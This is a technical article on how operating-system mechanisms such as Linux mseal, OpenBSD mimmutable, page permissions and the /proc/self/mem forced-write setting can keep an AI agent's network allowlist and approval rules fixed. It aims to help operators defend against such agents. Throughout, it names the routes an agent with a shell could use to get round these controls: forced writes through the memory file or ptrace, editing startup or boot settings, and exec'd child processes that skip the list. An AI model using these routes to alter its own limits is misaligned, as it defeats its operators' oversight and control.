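# Keeping Memory and Permissions Fixed Against AI Agents That Run Code

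## Memory, permissions and the two kinds of attacker

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands and use tools. When an agent can write and run its own programs, its operators usually want to prevent it from changing some things, such as the list of network hosts it may contact or the rules for which commands need a person's approval. Operating systems, processors and hypervisors (programs that run several operating systems at once on one machine) can keep these things fixed, some more firmly than others.

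A program cannot reliably protect memory that it controls, so anything that must stay fixed against the program needs a protection mechanism that the program cannot change. The strength of this protection depends on where the mechanism is located and on how much hardware and software must work correctly for it to hold. Security engineers call that hardware and software the trusted computing base.

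### Processes, pages and the kernel

A process is a running program together with the memory and permissions that the operating system has given it. The kernel is the core of the operating system. It has full control over the processor and memory and shares them out among the processes. A process can do arithmetic on its own data without the kernel's help, but it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, to open a file, send data over a network or start another process.

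Linux allocates memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. Programs use virtual addresses, which a part of the processor called the memory management unit translates into physical addresses in the memory chips. It does this with a page table, which the kernel keeps separately for every process. For example, virtual address 20,500 is in page 5, because 20,500 divided by 4,096 is 5 with a remainder of 20. If the table maps page 5 to physical page 812, the processor goes to byte 20 of physical page 812. Another process's table can map the same virtual address to a different physical page, so a process ordinarily has no address that refers to another process's memory.

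Each page also carries permission bits. The three basic permissions are to read the page, to write to it and to execute its contents as code. The Linux kernel documentation's *Page Tables* explains that the memory management unit raises a fault when an instruction tries to write to a read-only page. The processor then pauses the program, and the kernel sends it a signal that usually ends the process.

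A mapping is a continuous range of a process's addresses with one set of permissions and one source of contents. It can take its contents from a file or start out filled with zeros. The Linux manual page *mmap(2)* distinguishes two kinds of mapping, shared and private. When a process writes to a shared mapping of a file, the changes reach the file and every other process that maps the same region. When it writes to a private mapping, it gets its own copy of the page, and the file doesn't change. Either kind of mapping disappears when the process ends.

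The weak point of page permissions is that a process can change them on its own pages, using a system call named mprotect. According to the Linux man-pages' *mprotect(2)*, Linux always allows a process to make this call on any of its own addresses, except in one small area reserved for the kernel. The process can even make its own program code writable. A read-only mark therefore catches mistakes but does not stop code that can ask the kernel to remove it. The kernel does refuse some requests. For example, if a process opens a file only for reading and makes a shared mapping of it, a request to make that mapping writable fails. The protection comes from how the process opened the file, and the page's read-only mark adds nothing to it.

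When a process tries to use a file or another shared resource, the kernel checks the process's credentials, which are mainly numbers that identify a user and one or more groups. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, a child process inherits copies of its parent's user and group numbers. When a process starts a new program, its real user and group numbers stay the same, but the "effective" ones may change. The commands an agent runs are child processes, so without further restrictions they start with the rights of the program that launched them.

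### What "fixed" can mean

Suppose an operator lists the permitted network hosts in a single 4,096-byte page, called the policy page. "The policy page is fixed" can mean four different things, and a mechanism that guarantees one of them may not guarantee the others.

Keeping memory fixed can mean keeping the mapping fixed, so that the same addresses keep the same permissions and the same source. Linux lets a process place a new mapping at an exact address, and the kernel then discards any part of an older mapping that the new one overlaps. A program that looks up hosts in a list at that address would then read a different list, even though the original was unchanged.

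It can also mean that the page's 4,096 bytes do not change. Read-only permission in one process does not guarantee this. If the page is a shared mapping of a file, a second process that maps the same file for writing can change the bytes the first process reads.

A third meaning concerns the permissions of the process. If the agent's commands run in a process that may open any network connection, they can contact a host that the list omits, even if the policy page is unaltered.

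Finally, the protection also depends on the files loaded at startup. When the operator restarts the system, it rebuilds the page, its mapping and the new process's permissions from programs and settings on disk. If an agent is allowed to edit those files, a protection that holds while a process runs can fail after the restart.

### Two kinds of attacker

Much of the work on protecting memory assumes an attacker who has damaged some data inside a running program but cannot yet run their own code. Such a memory-corruption attacker might send a web browser a malformed image that triggers a bug and overwrites a pointer, a stored address that the program will later use.

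This attacker may manage to write instructions into memory, but the processor will not run them from a page that lacks execute permission. The attacker must instead misuse the program's existing code. A large program will contain a legitimate call to mprotect, and if the attacker has corrupted the address that the program passes to it, the program itself will make a trusted page writable. In *Introduction of mseal*, Xu gives this case, a corrupted pointer reaching a memory-management call, as the reason for sealing mappings on Linux. Sealing marks a mapping so that the kernel refuses later requests to change it, and Linux has no call to remove the mark. The planned first user was the Chrome browser on ChromeOS, which constantly processes untrusted data.

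An arbitrary-code attacker can run any program the process is able to run. An agent with a shell (a program that accepts typed commands) can do this from the start, by design, without needing a bug. It can write a program, run it, and make any system call that the kernel permits to that process. A seal still restricts such an attacker, since the kernel refuses the same requests whoever makes them, but the assumptions behind the seal no longer fit. Xu cautions that a sealed mapping is not immutable memory, because some kernel interfaces can still write to read-only pages and other controls have to block those writes. The seal also ends when the process exits or replaces itself with a new program, and code that can start programs at will does both routinely.

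The arbitrary-code attacker appeared first in the literature. In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force studied computers that users with different security clearances would share. According to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), defence had until then meant keeping outsiders away from the machine. The panel's "malicious user" already had legitimate access and could write programs. Anderson concluded that a system shared in this way must withstand a user who runs arbitrary programs to seize control of it. The defence therefore had to be in whatever controls the execution of programs.

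Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, thought it would help somewhat to give users less than full programming ability. Users confined to a query system or to fixed transactions have far fewer tools, but they can still probe for flaws with nonsensical parameters, commands out of sequence and unexpected interruptions. The same is true of an agent whose operators replace the shell with a short menu of tools.

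The panel also chose the term "malicious user" so that it would not have to distinguish a foreign agent from a disgruntled employee. The same approach works well for AI agents. An AI agent may attack its own limits because of goals it acquired in training, because it misunderstood a task, or because it read a web page containing instructions planted by someone else, which is called prompt injection. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) treats the language model as completely untrusted because of prompt injection, and requires that the protections hold even when an outsider controls the model's output. The cause of an attack does not change what a kernel can hold fixed, because the agent uses the same system calls in each case.

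### The reference monitor

Anderson's report is remembered mainly for its account of what a guard has to be like. It describes a system as subjects, such as users and running programs, that act on objects, such as files, devices and memory. (Linux uses the same vocabulary: in the Linux kernel documentation's *Credentials in Linux*, a process is a subject, and part of its credentials enters the security check whenever it acts.) A table lists what each subject may do to each object. The reference monitor is the component that checks every access against that table, and Anderson set three requirements for it:

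- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the monitor, the monitor's verdicts are worth nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If the check is suspended for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

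The last requirement came from the Air Force's experience with "tiger teams", which it used to attack its own systems. No team was known to have failed. Even a failed attack would have left the system's security unknown, as Anderson pointed out, because testing can find flaws but can't show that none remain.

Honeywell's HIS 635, a commercial machine of the time, showed how the requirements can conflict. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own part of memory, acting as a simple reference monitor. But programs needed the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the register's check suspended, so the check did not always apply. If GCOS III itself is considered the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and attackers had already broken into it in several exercises.

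The same analysis applies to Linux page tables. The processor checks permissions on every ordinary access that a process makes, so the second requirement seems to be met. But a process can request different permissions, and the kernel normally grants them for the process's own memory. The page table can guard against the process only if something makes the kernel deny these requests. The guard then includes the kernel code that denies them, and Linux is a much larger program than GCOS III was.

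Anderson also stated the assumptions behind a reference monitor, which are that the system has identified its users correctly, that nobody can physically tamper with the machine, that communications are protected and that the hardware works.

### Where the parts of an agent run

An agent works in a loop run by the harness, the program that passes the model's commands to the computer and applies the permission rules. The harness sends the model a text containing the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model's output may include a request to use a tool, such as a shell command. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the task is done or the loop reaches its step limit. The agent's commands or code run in the tool process, which may be a child process of the harness or the harness itself.

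The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are often not on the same machine as the tool process. Pirch and colleagues note that an agent may reach its model through a remote interface or host it locally. When the model is remote, the tool process has no page table entry for the weights and no file that contains them. It may still be able to reach everything local, including the harness's settings, its stored notes, and its record of which commands the user has approved.

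How exposed memory and permissions are depends on how the builder divides the software into processes. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source assistants in the style of OpenClaw, a popular agent that runs on the user's own computer and can install extensions. They report that all four control file access at the same privilege level at which they process incoming messages, and that in many such agents the model's interface, the permission checks and the tools share one trust domain. Some safety rules exist only as sentences in the model's instructions, which later text can override. The researchers excluded coding agents, which they considered to run in more tightly controlled environments, so the findings do not directly apply to them.

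The policy page can be stored in three places. The simplest is the tool process itself. An attacker who can run arbitrary code in that process shares its page table and can ask the kernel to make the policy page writable. The attacker can also open a connection without checking the page. Storing the page there gives some protection against a memory-corruption attacker but very little against an agent with a shell.

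The operator can instead keep the page in another process on the same kernel, such as a small program that all network traffic must pass through. The tool process then has no address that leads to the page. The kernel must also stop the tool process from connecting directly to the network, using the debugging interfaces that let one process write into another, and writing to the file that holds the list. Because one kernel enforces all of this, a serious flaw in it would expose the page along with everything else.

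The third place is outside that kernel. The tool process runs on a guest kernel, a separate operating-system kernel that serves only the sandboxed programs, while the host system or another machine holds the list and forwards only traffic the list permits. An agent that took over the guest kernel would still have to defeat the hypervisor or the hardware before it could touch the page. But if the host loaded the list at each start from a folder the agent is allowed to edit, the agent could change the list there without defeating either.

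## How a memory mapping is sealed

Sealing stops a process from using mprotect to make its read-only policy page writable. The kernel also blocks attempts to remove or replace a sealed mapping. Apple's systems provide sealing through the VM_FLAGS_PERMANENT flag, OpenBSD through the mimmutable system call, and Linux through the mseal system call.

### Where sealing came from

The Linux call grew out of work on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. V8 translates scripts into machine code while they run, so some of its memory must switch between writable and executable. Google's engineers wanted to add control-flow integrity, which checks that a program makes only the jumps its programmers intended. Their plan relied partly on protection keys, a processor feature that further restricts access to chosen memory pages.

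isopenbsdsecu.re's *mimmutable*, a page on a website critical of OpenBSD's defences, traces the idea to August 2022, when Stephen Röttger of Google and the Linux developer Dave Hansen discussed a way around those keys. An attacker without the right key could not write to a locked page. But the attacker could get the program to map a new page at the same address, and the new page would not have the lock. Making the mapping immutable would prevent that. Theo de Raadt, who leads OpenBSD, added mimmutable to that system in September 2022, and according to its manual page, OpenBSD's *mimmutable*, it first appeared in OpenBSD 7.3. Röttger's description of the V8 plan mentions both mimmutable and Apple's flag as existing protections. Jeff Xu of Google posted the first mseal patch for Linux in October 2023, and the call entered the kernel with version 6.10 in 2024.

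People disagree about how many attacks sealing stops. The critical website lists only a handful that depended on changing a library's mappings, among them iPhone jailbreaks, a hacking-competition entry and an exploit that the security firm Qualys wrote for OpenSSH. The OpenSSH exploit used libraries that the program unloads, which OpenBSD does not seal. The list also includes a technique called House of Muney, in which a damaged size field makes an ordinary request to free memory also unmap part of a neighbouring library, and a later allocation fills the gap with the attacker's data. *A deep dive into Linux's new mseal syscall*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that Qualys used this technique to exploit an old bug in the Qmail mail server.

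Trail of Bits describes mseal as a defence against remote attackers trying to run their own code, which an agent with a shell can already do.

### What the kernel does when a program calls mseal

The program passes mseal a start address, a length in bytes and a set of flags. The start address must lie on a page boundary, and the flags have no use yet and must be zero. For example, if the policy page is page 100 of the process's addresses, it starts at byte 409,600, and the program seals it by calling mseal with that address, a length of 4,096 and flags of 0. The kernel rounds the length up to whole pages, as Xu documents, so a request to seal 100 bytes at that address would seal the entire page.

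The kernel keeps a record of each mapping, with its addresses, its source and its permissions. Trail of Bits followed the call through the code of Linux 6.12:

1. The kernel checks the flags and the alignment and works out where the range ends, in this case at byte 413,696.
2. It takes a lock on the process's list of mappings, so that no other thread of the program can change the list in the meantime.
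3. It goes through the records and checks that they cover the whole range. If there is a gap, it stops with the error ENOMEM and seals nothing.
4. It goes through the records again and adds a flag, VM_SEALED, to each one. If the range covers only part of a mapping, the kernel splits the record so that the flag applies to that part alone.
5. It releases the lock.

Sealing can fail halfway through step 4. Linux limits how many mappings a process may have, and splitting a mapping can reach that limit after the kernel has sealed part of the range. Xu considers such cases rare. The call works only on 64-bit systems. Xu's text gives EPERM ("operation not permitted") as the error on 32-bit processors, while a newer copy of the Linux kernel documentation gives ENOSYS, the error for a missing system call, on 32-bit kernels. A harness that depends on a seal should treat any error as a failure.

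The kernel checks the flag only when a program tries to change the mapping. If a thread calls mprotect on the policy page, the kernel looks up the page's record, finds VM_SEALED set and returns EPERM. The kernel enforces the seal entirely in software. The seal is a single bit in kernel memory, which the process cannot address, so its reliability depends on the kernel code that tests it.

### The requests that a seal blocks

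Xu lists the system calls that the kernel refuses on a sealed mapping. A single call can cover several neighbouring mappings with only one of them sealed, and the calls differ in how they treat the unsealed ones.

| System call | What it could do to an unsealed policy page | What a refused call may do to unsealed neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| munmap | Remove the page and leave a gap for a new mapping | Nothing |
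| mmap at a fixed address | Replace the page with another | Undefined |
| mremap | Move or resize the mapping, or move another on top of it | Undefined |
| mprotect and pkey_mprotect | Make the page writable | May change those that come before the sealed mapping |
| madvise, with certain options | Discard the contents, so that the page reads as zeros | May change some of them |

The madvise call gives the kernel hints about how a program will use its memory, but some of its options discard pages. On memory that has no file behind it, this has the same effect as overwriting the contents with zeros. Discarding the policy page would therefore leave an empty list, which a harness might treat as "contact nobody" or as "no restrictions", depending on how its author wrote it. On a sealed mapping, the kernel refuses these options only if the calling thread has no permission to write to the memory,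 since a thread with that permission could write the zeros itself.

A refused call can now change mappings next to a sealed one, because a developer made the kernel's check faster. According to Xu's earlier documentation, the kernel checked the entire range before changing anything, so a refused call had no effect. It now checks each mapping as it reaches it. Suppose three one-page mappings are adjacent and only the last one, the policy page, is sealed. A request to make all three writable returns EPERM and leaves the policy page read-only, but the other two may already be writable. An author who keeps other read-only data next to the policy page should therefore seal that data too.

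### Sealing the policy page

To protect the host list, the harness must map the page, write the list into it, call mprotect to make the page read-only and then call mseal, in that order. After that, an ordinary write to the page causes a fault, and a request to make the page writable returns EPERM.

If the harness calls mseal while the page is still writable, the page stays writable. Any code in the process can then rewrite the list, and the harness cannot correct its mistake without a restart, because the kernel also refuses the mprotect call that would make the page read-only. The glibc developer Florian Weimer raised this point when he reviewed a draft manual entry in *linux: Add mseal syscall support* (Zanella, 2025). The draft described sealed memory as protected against modification, which Weimer called misleading, because sealing prevents changes to the mapping's record but not to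 the data.

Chrome had the same problem on OpenBSD. It keeps V8's settings in a variable that fills a whole page, much like the policy page. Chrome sets the variable at startup and then calls mprotect to make the page read-only. But OpenBSD automatically seals a program's ordinary data while it is still writable, so that call would have failed. De Raadt (2023) explains in *Introduce mseal() syscall* that the OpenBSD developers moved the variable to a special section that the system leaves unsealed. Chrome now fills in the page, makes it read-only and then seals it.

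A seal on writable memory can still be useful, because it also prevents non-executable memory from being made executable. Trail of Bits tested this with a small program that imitated an attack. The program placed machine code on its stack (the memory for a function's temporary data), called mprotect to make that page executable and jumped to it. Without a seal, the machine code ran and opened a shell. When the program sealed the page first, the kernel refused the permission change and the program crashed. Trail of Bits notes that an attacker could instead create a new executable mapping and copy the code there, though with more effort. Preventing this requires a restriction on the whole process, because a seal protects only the pages it is applied to.

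Even after the harness makes a page read-only and seals it, a process may still be able to change the page by using the kernel's debugging interfaces to have the kernel force a write.

### How long a seal lasts

Xu writes that Linux should never add a call to remove a seal, and the same rule applies to seals on files. A seal ends only when the process exits or calls exec (the family of calls that replace the program a process is running), when the kernel discards all of the process's mappings.

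Sealing is permanent, which complicates memory management. Xu warns against sealing memory from malloc, the standard allocation function, because the allocator can no longer return that memory to the system, even after the program frees it. Some shared-memory functions also create and remove mappings on a program's behalf. If the program seals one of these mappings, the later removal fails and the addresses remain in use until the process ends. A mapping is suitable for sealing only if the program will need it, unchanged, for as long as it runs.

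A Linux process starts another by calling fork, which creates a child with a copy of the parent's memory. Weimer asked in his review whether the child inherits the seals. The child does inherit them, according to the manual text Zanella wrote in reply and the current version in the glibc manual, Sourceware's *Memory Protection*.

Sealing the policy page does little to restrict an agent's shell commands. To run one, a harness typically forks, and the child process then calls exec to start the shell. The child has a sealed copy of the page until exec, which removes both the page and the seal. The harness's own page stays sealed, and the command cannot unseal it, but nothing makes the command check the list on that page before it opens a connection. The seal matters when the agent's code runs inside the process that holds the page, for example in a harness that executes the model's Python code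 in its own interpreter. Even then, the seal only keeps the list fixed and does not make the code check it.

### The dispute over the design

Xu's first patch had separate seals for munmap, mprotect, mremap and mmap. Each system call checked only its own seal and failed if the mapping had it. Xu argued that this would let developers add the feature step by step and let applications know exactly what they had sealed.

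Linus Torvalds, who heads Linux development, said it was wrong to seal a mapping against munmap alone, because other calls also unmap memory. Placing a new mapping over an old one with mmap removes the old one, and so does moving another mapping there with mremap. If a program had sealed its policy page only against munmap, an attacker could still have replaced the page through mmap. Torvalds said the kernel should decide whether to block a call based on what the call does, regardless of its name.

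De Raadt agreed, and described mseal as a copy of mimmutable with a far more complicated interface. Mimmutable, OpenBSD's call, takes only an address and a length. It marks the mapping, and the kernel checks the mark on every request to change the mapping's permissions, map something over it or remove it, whichever system call makes the request. De Raadt thought the separate seals "super dangerous", because developers would add one or two and believe they had finished, although a mapping is safe only with all of them. He also rejected the argument about applications, writing that they had no tool for inspecting seals and did not need one, because deciding what to seal is the system's job.

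This is Anderson's second requirement for a reference monitor, that the system must always invoke the check. With separate seals, a program could leave one path to its page unchecked without detecting it.

The version of mseal that entered Linux has a single seal that covers all these changes, and its flags argument, which could have selected seal types, is unused. Users can now also see which mappings are sealed, because a process's memory listing marks them with "sl", according to the Linux kernel commit that extended sealing to the kernel's own mappings.

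Xu wanted the design to leave room for restricting madvise, citing a warning from Jann Horn, another participant, that some madvise options effectively change a region's contents. De Raadt replied that madvise concerns the physical memory underneath a mapping, which in his view had nothing to do with the attacks. Linux blocks the destructive options despite his objection, and OpenBSD seems to have moved in the same direction. *More on mimmutable* (de Raadt, 2022) lists mmap, mprotect and munmap as the calls that fail on immutable pages. OpenBSD's current manual page adds madvise, msync and minherit (which controls what a forked child receives), with the qualification that the kernel refuses "most" such requests.

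### Automatic sealing on OpenBSD

De Raadt first expected applications and libraries to call mimmutable themselves. By October 2023 he reported that 99.9 per cent of the calls came from the dynamic loader, the program that puts an application and its shared libraries into memory at startup. The loader knows which parts of memory should never change, so application authors had almost nothing to do. The work took about a year, and he wrote that it covered OpenBSD's entire base system and more than 10,000 applications. Chrome was the only application that needed special treatment.

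According to de Raadt's message of November 2022, the kernel seals a new process's stack, the guard area beside the stack and a page it uses to deliver signals. When it loads a program that uses no shared libraries, it also seals the program's code, constants and data, except for two regions.

One exception is RELRO, a region that startup code must adjust before it becomes read-only. The startup code makes its changes and then seals the region. The other exception is a region that programmers mark as changeable. OpenBSD's C library marks a page that holds some of malloc's data this way, because malloc switches that page between read-only and writable as a safety measure.

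Shared libraries were harder to seal. When the kernel loads a program, it can seal everything and then unseal the exceptions. The loader is an ordinary program and cannot unseal memory, so it has to work out all the exceptions first and seal only the rest. De Raadt admitted to many bugs in the code that does this. If a program loads a library while it is running, the loader seals the library only if the program has promised never to unload it.

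De Raadt published memory listings to show the result. In the listing for cat, a small program that prints files, the only mapping not marked immutable was malloc's 4,096-byte page. He had removed most ordinary allocations from the listing, so it shows that the program's fixed parts were sealed but gives little information about memory the program requested while running. The program's variables were still writable because the system had sealed them as writable.

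### Automatic sealing on Linux

On most Linux systems the dynamic loader is part of glibc, the GNU C Library. In June 2024, before kernel 6.10 was released, glibc developer Adhemerval Zanella posted patches to make the loader seal programs in much the same way. *Memory sealing for the GNU C Library* (Corbet, 2024) describes the first version, which sealed a program's code and libraries by default. A setting let users turn sealing off or have the loader kill the program if any attempt to seal failed.

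Readers of Corbet's article pointed out that a C library that required mseal could fail to start any program in a container. A container packages a program with its own libraries but uses the host's kernel. That kernel may be older than the libraries and have no mseal call, or the container software may block recently added calls until its developers have judged them safe. mseal may also be unavailable to a harness that seals its own policy page inside a container, so the harness's author has to decide whether it should stop or continue without the seal.

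In the third version, Zanella made sealing optional for each program. When a developer requests it, the linker, the tool that assembles a program from compiled pieces, adds a mark called GNU_PROPERTY_MEMORY_SEAL to the program's file. According to GNU's *elf: Add GNU_PROPERTY_MEMORY_SEAL gnu property*, the loader should then seal the program's segments, the blocks of code and data it loads from the file. GNU's collection of linking tools, binutils, has supported the mark since version 2.44.

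The sixth version of *Add support for memory sealing* (Zanella Netto, March 2025) makes all sealing by the loader depend on a mark on the main program. Marks on libraries have no effect without it. The loader seals the program, the libraries it depends on and any library that the program has set never to be unloaded. Developers can put data in a special region that stays unsealed, as on OpenBSD. If the builders of glibc configure it to support kernels older than 6.10, the loader treats the mark as optional and continues when mseal is missing. If they require at least kernel 6.10, the loader enforces the mark.

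The patches also include a setting that turns sealing off for a program and its libraries, which helps with debugging and measuring performance. If the loader adopts this setting, an operator will have to keep the agent from changing either the setting or the program's file, because both take effect when the program starts.

So far glibc has released only part of this work. Corbet and Trail of Bits both thought sealing would probably arrive in version 2.41. Instead, version 2.43, released in January 2026, added a function named mseal that programs can call directly (Huettel, 2026, *The GNU C Library version 2.43 is now available*). Before that, programs had to make the system call by its number. Version 2.44 followed on 25 July 2026. Its announcement, forwarded to a security mailing list by Coopersmith (2026) as *The GNU C Library version 2.44 is now available, fixes 3 CVEs*, does not mention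 automatic sealing or the memory-seal mark among the new features.

A harness author should therefore not count on glibc 2.44 to seal anything automatically. Adding the mark to the program's file does no harm, but the harness has to call mseal itself and check the result to be sure that its policy page is sealed. In the 2023 discussion, De Raadt predicted that Linux would never go as far as OpenBSD in sealing memory. One of his reasons was that glibc sometimes makes a program's stack executable when it loads an old-style library, which it could not do if the stack were sealed. OpenBSD's developers control its kernel, loader and C library together, while glibc's developers have to support kernels and container software that other people maintain.

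### Mappings that the kernel creates

The kernel also adds a few mappings of its own to every Linux process. The best known is the vdso, a small piece of code that lets a program read the clock, for example, without a full system call. Programs never need to write to these mappings, so they are well suited to sealing. The kernel can seal them as it creates them if it was built with the CONFIG_MSEAL_SYSTEM_MAPPINGS option. Xu lists x86-64, arm64, loongarch and s390 as the supported processor types.

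During development, one participant suggested leaving the job to glibc. The reply, in the mailing-list thread *exec: seal system mappings*, was that the loader does not have the sizes of these mappings, and that the mappings differ between processor types.

The option is off by default because some programs need to move or remove these mappings. The Linux kernel commit names four:

- CRIU saves a running process to disk and restores it later.
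- User Mode Linux runs a Linux kernel as an ordinary process.
- rr records a program's execution so that a developer can replay it.
- gVisor runs sandboxed programs on a guest kernel.

Developers looked for a way to support both uses on one machine. According to LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, one proposal was a switch that a process could set to keep these mappings unsealed in programs it started afterwards. Andrei Vagin agreed that this would work for CRIU, which controls how it creates the restored processes, but said that gVisor might not be able to use it.

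An operator who confines agents with gVisor therefore has to leave the option off on that host. This sacrifices little protection, because sealing the vdso mainly hinders attackers who exploit memory corruption.

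## What a sealed mapping leaves open

The bytes in a sealed, read-only mapping can still change. Xu lists three ways a process can write to memory it has marked read-only: the file /proc/self/mem, the debugging call ptrace, and the userfaultfd feature. Xu says these exist "in a way, by design". Even if an operator blocks all three, an agent that runs its own code can still get around the sealed page without changing it.

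### Writing to read-only memory

Linux presents the memory of each process as a file. For process 4000 the file is /proc/4000/mem, and any process can reach its own at /proc/self/mem. When a program writes to this file, the kernel finds the page and writes to it on the program's behalf, so the processor's check of page permissions doesn't apply. For many years the kernel also always ignored a missing write permission. A write that ignores it is called a forced write, and kernel developers call the behaviour FOLL_FORCE, after the flag that requests it in the code.

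A seal doesn't stop forced writes, because they don't change the mapping's record. After such a write, the policy page is still read-only and sealed at the same address, but it lists different hosts. A kernel setting can restrict forced writes through the memory file.

Debuggers such as gdb use ptrace to control another program. To stop the program at a chosen point, a debugger overwrites part of its code with a special instruction called a breakpoint. That code is normally read-only, so ptrace has to force the write. The kernel first checks whether the debugger has permission to trace the other process, and the operator can take that permission away. The operator can use a security module, which adds permission checks inside the kernel, such as Yama, which limits which processes may trace which. The operator can also use a filter that makes the kernel refuse the ptrace call altogether.

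When a program touches a page that has no contents in memory yet, it triggers a page fault, and the kernel normally supplies the contents. With userfaultfd, a program can handle some of these faults and supply the contents itself, even for pages it has no permission to write to. This helps when a running program moves to another machine and fetches its memory piece by piece. An operator who doesn't need the feature can build the kernel without it or filter out the call.

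### Why Linux kept forced writes

Linux restricted writing to a process's memory file, which is in the proc file system, until version 2.6.39 in 2011. The developer who lifted the restriction said that writing to the file was "no longer a security hazard", a claim that Ratiu (2024) quotes ironically in *proc*. Attackers later used the file in several exploits. Brauner (2024), in *vfs procfs*, describes one that got around the protection on "noexec" storage, from which the kernel refuses to start programs. The attackers copied a program from such storage into the memory of a running process. The program contained its own loader, so it could then run more programs from the same storage.

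In 2016, Jann Horn, who later listed the three exceptions for the developers of mseal, proposed a general control on writes that override read-only memory. Android uses SELinux, a security module that checks each process's actions against a written policy, to limit the sources from which a process may load code. A forced write can change the code after SELinux has approved it. Horn (2016), in *mm*, therefore added a hook, a point at which security modules can allow or refuse an action, to writes that override read-only memory. The hook also covered writes by hardware devices, because some drivers let a device write to addresses that a program names even when the pages are read-only. In a companion patch, Horn (2016), in *selinux*, made forced writes to private executable mappings depend on an SELinux permission called execmem. The check would apply only after an administrator had switched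 on a new policy option, to avoid breaking existing systems. Ten years later, Horn still described much of this gap as open.

In May 2017 Torvalds tried a simpler change, removing forced writes from the memory file, but he restored them three weeks later. In *Yes, people use FOLL_FORCE ;)*, Torvalds (2017) quotes the two developers who had complained. One was Robert O'Callahan of rr, a debugger that records and replays programs. During replay, rr often changes read-only code and data to match the recording. O'Callahan said that rr could work around the removal, but that doing so might have serious drawbacks.

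The other was Keno Fischer, who worked on the programming language Julia. Julia's compiler produces machine code while a program runs, and it wrote that code through /proc/self/mem, so no page had to be writable and executable at the same time. Fischer considered this a security measure because an attacker would have to make system calls to misuse it, which is harder than overwriting some memory. He was right about attackers who rely on memory corruption, but an agent with a shell can make system calls from the start and can use /proc/self/mem to write to a read-only page.

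Torvalds also concluded that he could not limit forced writes to active debuggers, because Julia wrote to its own memory with no debugger attached.

### The 2024 setting and the 2026 default

Adrian Ratiu took up the problem again in 2024 with a patch that let Linux distributions tune access to the memory file in some detail. Christian Brauner, who maintains much of the kernel's file-system code, passed the patch on to Torvalds in July, though he disliked the level of detail because a distribution would have to understand what forced writes imply. Torvalds refused the request after looking at the patch because he found the code too ugly to accept.

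Torvalds then revived an old patch of his that let only debuggers force writes. In his July 2024 message in the thread *proc*, he argued that gdb was the only common user of the feature and that the others were rare and specialised. He acknowledged that the change would not suit Julia, and suggested a setting with the values "never", "ptrace" and "always". Ratiu wrote the final version, which entered Linux 6.12 through Brauner's *Merge tag 'vfs-6.12.procfs'*.

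The setting applies to the memory file only, so ptrace's own write requests work the same way under all three values:

| Setting | A process writes to its own read-only page through the memory file | An attached debugger does so through the memory file | An attached debugger uses ptrace's own write request |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| ptrace | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
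| never | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

Under "ptrace", the kernel forces a write only if the process requesting it is tracing the target and the target still has the memory to which the file refers. A process can't trace itself, so it can't force a write to its own memory. Polensky's (2026) test for this case, in *ptrace*, passes only if the write fails with EIO, an input/output error.

The "ptrace" value is enough only if nothing the agent starts can trace the process that holds the policy page. A process can't trace itself, but another process with the same user ID may be allowed to trace it. An operator who relies on this setting also has to restrict tracing.

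Whoever builds the kernel chooses the default, and the machine's operator can override it with the boot parameter proc_mem.force_override. The kernel stores the value in memory that becomes read-only after startup, so it normally stays the same until the next restart. To change it, an agent would have to edit the boot settings and wait for a restart. If the operator misspells the value, the kernel keeps the built-in default, so it is worth testing that the restriction is active.

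In 2026, Torvalds changed the default from "always" to "ptrace" in *proc*, calling the change a "gentle nudge". He noted that the setting was 18 months old and that he had used "ptrace" on his own machines since the setting was introduced. He would have liked to remove forced writes altogether but did not think it realistic. The change was in place by 16 April 2026, when Brown (2026) reported in *selftests/mm* that some of the kernel's own memory tests had started failing. Brown changed the tests to request the old setting.

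Many systems will keep the old behaviour even after an upgrade. People who build kernels usually reuse their configuration file from the previous version, and a new default applies only to options missing from that file. Files from kernel 6.12 onwards already include this option, typically set to "always". Torvalds intended this, because he didn't want to change how any existing system behaved. An operator therefore can't tell from the version number whether a kernel permits forced writes, and has to check the configuration and the boot parameter. Someone who supplies only the agent's container can't choose the setting, because the container uses the host's kernel.

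### The Android patches of August 2026

Android was among the systems still using "always" in August 2026. That month, Horn (2026) proposed a way for SELinux to block forced writes on such systems, in *proc,security,selinux*. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, had built a remote attack on Pixel phones that relied partly on /proc/self/mem.

The attack began with a memory-corruption bug in an Android service. SELinux did not allow this service to create executable memory or trace processes, but Project Zero could still use the memory file to overwrite the service's existing code with instructions that then attacked the kernel. SELinux did not stop the write because the kernel skips the hook it uses for process tracing when a process opens its own memory file, which it treats as "introspection". Horn (2026), in *proc*, explains that "ptrace" would have prevented this,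 but that nobody knows how soon Android could adopt it, given how much third-party code runs on its devices.

Horn's patches add a hook for the missing case. In the first version, SELinux allowed the write if the process had either the execmem permission or the tracing permission. Smalley (2026), in *selinux*, objected that accepting either of two permissions is unusual in SELinux and likely to lead to mistakes, and asked why the tracing permission alone would not be enough. A week later, Horn (2026), in *selinux*, posted a version that required only the tracing permission, and Smalley approved it the same day. Stoakes (2026), in *proc*, approved the new hook on 26 August.

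Brauner (2026), in *proc*, welcomed the patches and named two gaps they leave. The first is that ptrace's write requests can still override read-only permission when the setting is "never". Horn answered that a debugger needs either these requests or the memory file to set breakpoints. He thought anyone who wants to stop forced writes through ptrace should probably block ptrace completely, or at least restrict it to operations that mostly read.

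Brauner's second gap is process_vm_writev, a call that copies data into a process's memory. He wrote that only a system call filter restricts it. Horn partly corrected this, pointing out that the kernel checks whether the caller may trace the target process and that modules such as Yama can block the call, except when a process writes to its own memory. Ratiu notes that the call respects page permissions, so it can't change a read-only page. That makes it a smaller threat to the policy page than a forced write, though it can still change writable data in the same process.

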